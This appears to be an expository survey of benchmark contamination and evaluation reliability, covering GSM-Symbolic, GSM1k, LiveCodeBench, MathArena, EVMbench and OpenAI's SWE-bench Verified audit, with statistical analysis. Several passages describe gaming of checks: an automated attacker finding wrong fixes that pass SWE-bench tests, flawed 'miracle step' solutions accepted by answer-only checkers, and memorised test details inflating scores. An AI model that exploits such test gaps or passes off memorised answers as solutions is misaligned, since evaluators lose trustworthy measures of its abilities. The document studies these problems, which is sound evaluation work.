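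The non-significant results for the other 12 models don't show that those models were unaffected. With 100 originals and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, a test at the 5% level would miss a real drop of five points about seven times in ten. Eight significant results out of 20 is also many more than the one expected by chance, although the results aren't independent because all the models answered the same originals.

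Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection about arithmetic and checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers. They found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and any mistake spoils the answer, arithmetic mistakes alone would lower the score from 95.7% to 93.4%. That is about two of the eight points the model lost, which agrees with the finding by Długosz and colleagues that large numbers don't explain Gemma's drop.

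### Smaller kiwis

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding irrelevant facts to problems. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On such items, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra fact didn't generally help.

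*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new run with GPT-4o and two more recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its items with irrelevant facts, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Scores on these fell by almost as much as in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added fact was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of the 945 items. On those, the models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

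The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra facts mattered. For some items this is convincing. If a question says that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed" and counted for fewer points, a careful reader would change the total. But the audit also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, and kept one about unpaid days off in a past month, though the second seems no more irrelevant than the first. A second auditing model kept 36% of the items, compared with the first model's 12%, and the two agreed only slightly better than chance. The remaining drops were insignificant under either audit.

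The audit may also be circular. If GPT-5.5 tends to treat irrelevant facts as relevant, it will label as ambiguous the same items that other models get wrong, and removing them will make the drop disappear whether or not a person would find them ambiguous. Human auditors could settle this. With only 117 items, a real drop of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. The post does show that a large drop on altered items is hard to interpret until someone has checked the alterations. Its comparison covers only added facts, so it doesn't show whether recent models still lose points when the numbers change.

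### When the old method fails

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the structure of their items by adding conditions. In one item, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One extra condition lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and a second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the hour costs $18. With two extra conditions per item, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 94.9% to 88.0%, and o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than without them. Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall may have nothing to do with memory.

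*MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates a change of numbers from a change of method more carefully. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), *MATH-Perturb* takes MATH problems of the highest difficulty level and makes a simple and a hard version of each. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one, even though the hard version's wording is close to the original.

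Another MATH item illustrates the difference. It asks which value of *x* makes *x*² − 14*x* + 3 smallest, and the shortcut is to halve the 14. Halving still works for *x*² − 18*x* + 5, where it gives 9. But if the original question also requires *x* to be at least 10, the shortcut gives 7 when the right answer is 10.

A model that does well on the simple versions and badly on the hard ones may have learned the shortcut without learning when it applies. But *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* notes that the hard changes also make the problems somewhat more complex. The wrong answers help show whether the shortcut or the added complexity is the cause. If a model keeps answering 7, it is applying the shortcut, whereas scattered errors suggest that the problem is too hard for it.

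### Does the altered test still measure the same thing?

An altered test is useful as a replacement only if a model gains nothing on it from having seen the original, and if it still measures what the original measured. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, call these properties contamination resistance and fidelity. They measure both by comparing results item by item:

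fidelity = share of items on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and altered versions

resistance = share of altered items on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result

Comparing total scores isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did with LNE-blocking.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, all cleared by three contamination detectors, on each of five benchmarks. In the mild condition, they mixed the test items with 20,000 other examples and trained once on the mixture. In the intensive condition, they trained three times on the test items alone. They then tried 20 ways of altering a test. The table shows five results for MMLU.

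| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| New wording, added context, and reworded, reordered and extra options | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New analytical question on the same material | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small changes left the test almost as contaminated as before. Large changes helped, but in effect produced a different test. A fidelity of 0.666 is weaker than it looks, because a model that scores 60% on two unrelated tests would get the same result on both questions in 52% of pairs by chance. None of the methods that kept the meaning of the questions significantly improved resistance to contamination on all five benchmarks.

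Low fidelity can mean that a question has become harder or that its recorded answer is now wrong. One method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. The four methods that generate new questions also get the new answers from a language model, which can make mistakes.

Results on one benchmark, RepliQA, partly contradict the study's pessimistic conclusion. Its questions are about invented people and places, and translating them into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962. Clean models may have solved so few of these questions that translating them could change little. The 20 methods don't include templates with new numbers, so the results don't apply directly to GSM-Symbolic. Templates have an advantage over most of the methods because a memorised answer is no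 longer right.

### Training on the generator

If a generator is public, developers can use it to produce unlimited training data as well as unlimited new test items. Apple, for example, published the templates for GSM-Symbolic. Angulo and colleagues classify a new item from a familiar template as a separate form of contamination, because the model may have learned the pattern instead of the skill the test is meant to measure.

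How much such training helps depends on how closely its templates match the test's. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 items from 50 templates with one extra condition. Its score rose slightly on other templates with one extra condition and fell on templates with two. Training on a test's own templates would probably help much more, as fine-tuning on semantic duplicates did on MuSR.

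Srivastava and colleagues planned to keep their generator private and publish three new sets of variants every quarter. Outsiders can't check code they can't see, and they could spot the fault in the spinner item only because the paper prints that part of the code. Keeping the generator private also offers limited protection, because anyone who compares three published variants of an item can see which parts change and can often write a similar generator.

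## What do held-out and newly written test sets show?

Every variant starts from an item that the model may already have seen. Testers can avoid this problem by using items that are new to the model. The three main ways to do this are to keep a test private, to collect items that appeared after the model's training cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), and to write a new test that matches an old public one and compare the model's scores on the two.

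| Design | Whom outsiders must trust | How it can leak | When to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | The holder, who alone can check the items and decides who sees them | Through staff, funders and the companies whose models take the test | When people who train models have had the items, or models solve nearly all of them |
| Dated stream | The developer, who states the cutoff date | Old problems reappear in new contests, and later models train on published items | Item by item, as models' cutoffs pass the publication dates |
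| Matched set | The writers, who have to make the new items as hard as the old | Like a private set while it is secret, like any public test afterwards | When it leaks, or when models solve nearly all of both sets |

### Matching a new test to an old one

If a model solves 85% of an old test and 78% of a new one, it may have memorised some of the old items, or the new items may be harder. To rule out harder items, the tests must be matched so that a model that had seen neither would get the same score on both, apart from chance. The rebuilt ImageNet test was not matched this closely to the original, and most of the apparent drop in scores came from how the researchers had chosen the images.

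Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test called GSM1k to match GSM8K. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Someone else then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final review. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the team removed another 170 problems to correct for this, leaving 1,205.

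Three checks tested how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in groups of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

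None of these checks is precise. Fourteen people each solved about four problems per test, which gives only about 60 solutions for each test, and results under a time limit depend on speed as well as difficulty. The old models can solve very few problems from either test. The main results are better evidence. Several strong models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k. If GSM1k were noticeably harder, their scores should have dropped too.

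### Which models fell, and why

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size and release. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both tests. All the models answered the same items, so an unlucky choice of items can't easily explain why some families' scores fell and those of similarly skilled families didn't.

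The models whose scores fell could still do arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as much as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data of its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. A leak also raises a strong model's score less. By the mixture formula, a model that would solve 95% of unseen items gains at most 5 points from memorising the whole test. The leading models may therefore have seen GSM8K even though they show no gap.

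To test whether memorisation caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to GSM8K's test items. Models that assigned the items higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the body reports it as the correlation itself, which fits the other statistics better. In that case, log-probability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by gap size.

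Some models don't fit the pattern. The text was least predictable for Mixtral-8x22b and most predictable for its instruction-tuned version, yet their gaps were similar. The text was also very predictable for the Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K items, but they had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although the text was fairly unpredictable for it. It was trained with feedback on each step of its working, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback passed on correct solutions to GSM8K problems. They also say a gap can come from training on data that resembles the test, or from choosing the version of a model that scores best on the test.

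### The price of a small gap

Small gaps take many items to detect. If each test has *n* items and the model solves a share *p* of them, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a test at the 5% level to detect a real gap 80% of the time, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the same multiple to state what their own comparisons could have missed. Solving for *n* with a gap of *d* gives

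*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (2.8/*d*)².

Detecting a gap of 3 points near an accuracy of 80% requires 2 × 0.16 × (2.8/0.03)², or about 2,800 items in each test. An 8-point gap requires only about 390 items, but a 1.5-point gap requires about 11,000. At GSM1k's survival rate, producing 2,800 finished problems would require about 4,900 drafts.

The newly written GSM1k has 1,205 items, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319. For a model near 80% accuracy, comparing scores on the two has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.5 points, so the largest drops are well established. A true gap of 3 points would be statistically significant only about 47% of the time. Even with unlimited new problems, that figure would stay just below 80%, because GSM8K's test set has its own sampling error.

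### Before and after the cutoff

Programming contests keep publishing new problems, so testers can use those instead of writing their own. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from three contest websites and recorded when each appeared. On problems from one of the sites, LeetCode, a DeepSeek model did much worse on those published from September 2023, the month the model was released, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on those published from November 2023, just after its stated training cutoff. If harder problems were the only cause, both models should have got worse at the same time.

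A model can score lower on questions from after its cutoff without having memorised the earlier answers, because it knows more about the period just before the cutoff and its knowledge goes out of date afterwards. Zhang and Stadie gave five recent models forecasting questions that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. In a simple before-and-after check, this difference would have looked like leakage.

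Their remedy is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, because genuine knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop at a particular date. They also subtract any drop in comparison models for which nothing changes on that date. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems just before its cutoff and 45% just after, while the comparison models go from 80% to 74%. The model fell 15 points and the comparison models fell 6, which leaves a drop of 9 points at the cutoff.

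On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date they tested. This is stronger evidence than the original drops, but it covers only problems within 160 days of each cutoff and doesn't show how much the whole score is inflated.

Zhang and Stadie's results for newer models come from forecasting questions and are less clear. GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with archived forecasts by other OpenAI models, but not when they compared it with models from MiniMax and Anthropic. Three other recent models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, but the test was too weak to rule out small leaks.

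A model can score equally well on problems from before and after its training cutoff even if it saw the earlier ones in training. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the original solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs, but not on the rewritten ones, even though their training data hadn't changed. The new wording may have made the stored solutions harder to recall. Equal scores on questions that a language model wrote or rewrote are weak evidence of what the tested model had seen.

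### The same contest a year later

Mathematics contests come with results from human contestants, which help to correct for differences in difficulty. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school contests, AIME and HMMT. It assumed that an uncontaminated model would rank at the same percentile of contestants in both years. If the top tenth of students scored 80% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, a model that scored 80% on the older contest should score about 70% on the newer one.

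On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points above this expectation, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The excess on HMMT was much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less likely to be in training data because it is less famous.

Each AIME edition has only 30 problems. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of up to 10 points, so an excess of 10 to 20 points in one model could be chance. Balunovic and colleagues ran each problem four times and counted all the answers separately in their confidence intervals, but repeating a problem gives little information about how the model would do on other problems. Finding an excess in several models doesn't rule out chance either, because they all answered the same 60 questions. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than students, every model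 would look contaminated. QwQ's 40-point excess is hard to explain this way.

A recently published problem may not be new. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem had similar versions already online. Most were easy problems that the models would probably have solved anyway.

### When a stream runs dry

MathArena's contests were useful as tests for about a year. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same project, leading models now solve nearly everything in the easier contests, and only one of the original sources, the puzzle website Project Euler, is still in active use. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Comparing models' scores on two years' contests shows little once both scores are near the maximum.

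The project has moved on to harder material, including questions that a language model drafts from new research papers and people then review. GPT-5.5 scores 74% on research-level questions, which models have to answer without web search because the papers are public. As *Test of Time* implies, steady scores on such questions before and after a cutoff would be weak evidence that a model has not memorised test items.

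Some coding benchmarks that were updated with new problems are also out of date. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, describes that release as useful only for comparison with earlier research. The last public set from LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder successor, covers July to September 2025. Anyone who wants uncontaminated problems for a 2026 model has to collect them from later contests. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which use software bugs, still add new tasks.

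### Who holds the private items

A private test set doesn't need constant renewal, but outsiders have to trust its holder. Balunovic and colleagues object that nobody else can verify the results and that the holder can give some companies access and refuse others. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to many of the problems and solutions, and critics complained that Epoch hadn't made this clear from the start. FrontierMath also had some wrong reference answers, which secrecy makes harder for outsiders to find.

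OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't prove that it trained on them. Epoch kept some problems back from the company, and a model trained on the shared problems should do worse on those. But this comparison is imprecise when the held-back set is small. Suppose a test's owner shares 250 problems and keeps back 50, and a model solves about half. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/250 + 0.25/50), or 7.7 points, so the gap would have to be about 22 points for the comparison to detect it 80% of the time. The two sets also have to be equally difficult, which is easiest to ensure if the owner picks the held-back problems at random.

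ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which the player has to work out unfamiliar rules. Its organisers don't publish the puzzles in their semi-private sets, but to test a commercial model they have to send these puzzles to the company's servers. The company doesn't receive the reference answers, but people can work them out, so the organisers have to trust the company not to store the puzzles. They can keep a set fully private only by testing models on their own machines. Even then, developers can learn a little about the answers from the scores, which is why the Ladder and the reusable holdout limit what developers see.

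Scale AI had the same problem with GSM1k, because it sent the questions to the providers of closed models. Zhang and colleagues believed that providers don't usually train on such queries, but they kept back a small number of finished problems as a precaution. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had kept back, this would point to a leak. They also committed to publishing GSM1k once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. A fixed release date lets outsiders eventually check the items, but keeps the test secret while it is most useful.

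### A new test made from old reports

Keeping a test private doesn't help if its source material is already public. OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that control funds on a blockchain. Its 120 flaws come from 40 past security audits.

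OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells such audits, objected that most of the audit reports were public before the tested models' cutoffs. The reports date mainly from 2024 and 2025. By OpenZeppelin's account, the cutoff is May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. EVMbench blocked web access during the test and included a canary string in some of its files, but neither step stops a model from recalling a report it has already trained on.

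Angulo and colleagues use the term "derivative contamination" for cases where the material behind a test item has leaked but the item itself has not. In their classification, a private test set prevents only direct leaks of its own items. Their example is a private medical test that is contaminated from the day its makers finish it, because they wrote it from published case reports.

The objection shows that the models could have learned the answers, but not that their scores are too high. The best agent in the original results found only 45.6% of the flaws, so even if it had trained on every report, it still missed most of the flaws they described. Comparing scores on older and newer audits could measure the effect, but about 36 of the 40 audits date from before August 2025. OpenZeppelin reviewed audits from after that month and considers four of the serious flaws listed there invalid, so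 the uncontaminated part of the benchmark is both small and disputed.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried a fresh set instead. They collected 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. Their best agent found 65% of the flaws behind these attacks, compared with a best result of 47.5% on the EVMbench audits. But none of the agents managed to carry out an attack in 110 attempts, although the original EVMbench results included a success rate of 72.2% on selected tasks. (Zhou works for BlockSec, another security firm.)

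A poor match between the sets explains these differences more simply than memorisation does. If memorisation were the cause, it would seem to account for all of the agents' success at exploiting flaws and none of their success at finding them. Each new case has exactly one flaw, which had already caused a real loss, whereas an audit usually contains several, some of which may never have been exploited. In the new attack tasks, agents also got no hints and had to obtain the necessary tokens themselves. Peng and colleagues show that success on EVMbench doesn't carry over to realistic attacks, but we can't tell from their fresh set how much the old reports helped.

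### What a random half can't catch

The surest way to match two test sets is to split one benchmark at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Both halves come from the same writers and sources, so any difference in difficulty is due to chance. A model that has memorised public items will score higher on the public half.

This comparison misses any training that helps equally with both halves. Let *s* be the score a model would have without special preparation, *g* the gain from training aimed at the benchmark as a whole and *m* the extra gain from memorised items. Then

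public half = *s* + *g* + *m*
private half = *s* + *g*

and the difference is *m*, however large *g* is. With *s* = 60%, *g* = 10 points and *m* = 5 points, the model scores 75% on the public half and 70% on the private half. The private score looks clean but is still 10 points higher than the model would have managed without the preparation.

Developers can produce such a gain by training on questions in the benchmark's format, texts from the same sources or problems built on the same templates. Semantic duplicates of MuSR items had this effect in the split-half experiment. GSM1k has part of the same weakness because its writers worked from GSM8K examples. Training on many GSM8K-style problems should raise scores on both tests.

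To detect *g*, testers need a test of the same skill by other writers using other sources. But the less the new test resembles the old one, the less certain testers can be that the two are equally hard. They can partly correct for this by also testing a second model that has had no special preparation. If the suspect model falls from 85% on the old test to 70% on the new one, and the second model falls from 80% to 74%, the suspect model has lost 9 points more than the change in difficulty seems to explain.

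The clean model's performance must change between the tests as the suspect model's would have without the preparation. A much weaker model may not meet this condition. In one of Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, the estimated leak rose to 0.055 on their scale when they used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, although a better-matched model had shown no significant leak.

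## What mistakes do checkers make?

A test's scores are only as accurate as its checker's verdicts, even if no model has seen the items. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey mostly covers checkers that developers use to train language models. The table shows some of the error rates the survey reports.

| Checker | Task | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rules | Mathematics | Almost none | 7–14% |
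| Matching rules | General science | – | 42–65% |
| Original MBPP tests | Short Python programs | 15.3% | – |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak LLM judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

A dash means that the survey gives no figure. The rubric figures may be shares of all verdicts, in which case the actual error rates are higher than those figures. A language model can also be too strict, as AceMath-7B-RM is. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, as well as on its type.

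### Right answers in unexpected forms

A strict matching rule seldom accepts a wrong answer, because a wrong answer is unlikely to equal the recorded one by accident. But a right answer can take many forms, and the rule rejects any that its author didn't foresee. This probably explains the high rejection rate on science questions, since more of those answers contain units or words.

How often a checker rejects correct answers depends a lot on its settings. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in forms certified to be mathematically identical and tested them on four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two set-ups of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one set-up's failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

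Xin also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. That tolerance makes sense for a measured length, but a count of 12,346 is wrong if the right count is 12,345.

*TinyV* reports that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule were right. This figure is easy to mistake for the false-negative rate, which is the share of right responses that are rejected. In the earlier example of 100 responses, the checker rejected 35, of which 3 were right. Those 3 were 8.6% of its rejections but 5% of the right responses, so its false-negative rate was 5%.

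Rules that check only the final answer also accept answers that the working doesn't support. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people read such solutions by a small Qwen model and sorted the flaws into six types. In one type, an invalid step gives the right result by coincidence, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4.

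Mang and colleagues then chose 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed working, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5's working was flawed in 4 of 29 solutions, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The shares are probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked these for having led the small model to flawed working.

Some of the flawed solutions contain a "miracle step", where the right result appears with nothing leading up to it. To see whether the small model already had the answer, Mang and colleagues made it reply without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems with a miracle step and 63% of problems with other flaws. The difference is consistent with memorisation, but only 21 of the 131 flaws they counted were miracle steps. If the percentages come from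 those 131 cases, the 20-point difference is only about twice its standard error.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Wrong reference answers are a separate fault, because improving the comparison can't fix them. If a share *w* of the reference answers is wrong, a flawless solver marked by a flawless comparison scores only 1 − *w*. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions. The only remedy they found that had worked was rechecking the reference answers.

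In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had been a wrong reference answer, a perfect solver could have scored at most 58% on the old version. Errors can also be in the wording of a question, so the actual maximum may have been higher.

Wrong and incomplete references also interfere with research on checkers. Zhu and Kang (2026) built a set of false labels from answers that a model had apparently got wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of these answers were right and only appeared wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

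When an item's reference answer is wrong, a model that has memorised the test can pass the item, while a model that solves the problem correctly fails it. In the GSM8K problem about Tina's soda, for example, the right answer is 14 but the reference answer is 11. A model that answers 11 has either made the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution or seen that solution.

### Wrong programs that pass

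Software tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so they can accept a program that fails on other inputs. Suppose a program should sort a list, and none of the test lists contains the same number twice. A program that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers will pass every test.

Longer test suites catch some of these programs. Gupta and Joshi report that Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, and models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. But a longer suite can also reject correct programs. The 15.3% in the table is the share of programs rejected by a longer suite that MBPP's original tests had accepted. When C. Zhang (2026) inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, so the true rate is roughly half as high.

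Someone who searches for a gap in the tests will find one more often than a model that is trying to solve the problem. Rajan (2026) used an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts. The attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests in 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, and in 18.4% it needed only one attempt. These percentages count tasks with a gap, so they don't measure how often the tests accept a wrong fix. When a language model wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference fix.

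Formal proof checkers have a similar weakness. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Its checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them.

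### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Tests that reject correct programs are harder to notice, because each rejection looks like a failure of the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such tests. The original SWE-bench (2023) took its tests from the programmers' own fixes, and models can't see the tests. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 kept after review became SWE-bench Verified.

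By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged.

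The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The table gives OpenAI's percentages as numbers of problems and as shares of the whole benchmark.

| Result of the audit | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide: they check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
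| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |
| Not audited | 362 | – | 72.4% |

One of the narrow tests belongs to a task from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmers created for their fix but which isn't mentioned in the task's bug report. A working solution that uses a different function name fails with an import error.

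A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has tests that check more than its description covers. The description mentions one fault, a function that misses zero as a root of certain equations, but the programmers fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that OpenAI audited, though it is often misread as the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. This kind of fault is probably much rarer among the other 362, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard. Those 362 problems could still have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures can't reveal.

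If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is rough, because OpenAI says only that the faults make the problems extremely difficult or impossible. Still, it suggests that SWE-bench Verified could by then measure little further improvement.

### A remembered detail

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned from text about that later release.

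Memory raises a model's score much more on an item whose tests require an unstated name than on a sound item. Suppose a model can repair the bug 90% of the time but guesses the name only 10% of the time. It passes the tests 9% of the time, while an equally skilled model that remembers the name passes 90% of the time, a difference of 81 points. If the tests accepted every correct repair, remembering the fix could add at most 10 points.

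A strong model's skill usually limits how much it gains from a leak, but not when a test requires something skill can't supply, such as a specific name. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the field had gained in six months. OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 remembered all 31, and some of the required names may have been easy to guess.

To find out whether other companies' models had seen the benchmark too, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had each problem's description, reference fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. An LLM judge rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

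All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's number and part of its description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It gave the exact condition added in the fix, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed and quoted the programmers' comment word for word.
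- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number and reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest, because a good programmer could guess most of that fix from the hint. A comment quoted word for word is much harder to explain without memory. The examples show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how much memory raised any model's score, because OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered.

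OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation and no complete fix recalled from memory. But in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are also broken. If no honest solution could pass a broken task, the highest honest score would be about 70%. In Cursor's study, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% even without internet access or version history. If Cursor used the public tasks, either some broken tasks can still be passed honestly or the model knew details that the task descriptions leave out.

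### Why LLM judges let wrong answers through

An LLM judge can recognise a right answer in a form that no rule covers, but the same flexibility leads it to accept some wrong answers. Some judges accept replies with no content. Gupta and Joshi infer that judges generally lean towards accepting answers, partly because most of the responses that judges disagree about are wrong.

One of their main examples is weaker evidence than it appears. It is the judge that made 168 false positives and 81 false negatives on 500 MATH-500 responses. If *R* of the responses were right, its discrimination gap was

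1 − 168/(500 − *R*) − 81/*R*.

This value is at most 0.035, which it reaches when *R* is about 205. The judge could hardly tell right responses from wrong ones, however many were right, so we can learn little about competent judges from its errors.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges of longer work. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs a research report or the record of a coding session with one requirement from a rubric. Two groups of people independently decided whether the work met the requirement. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the cases and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

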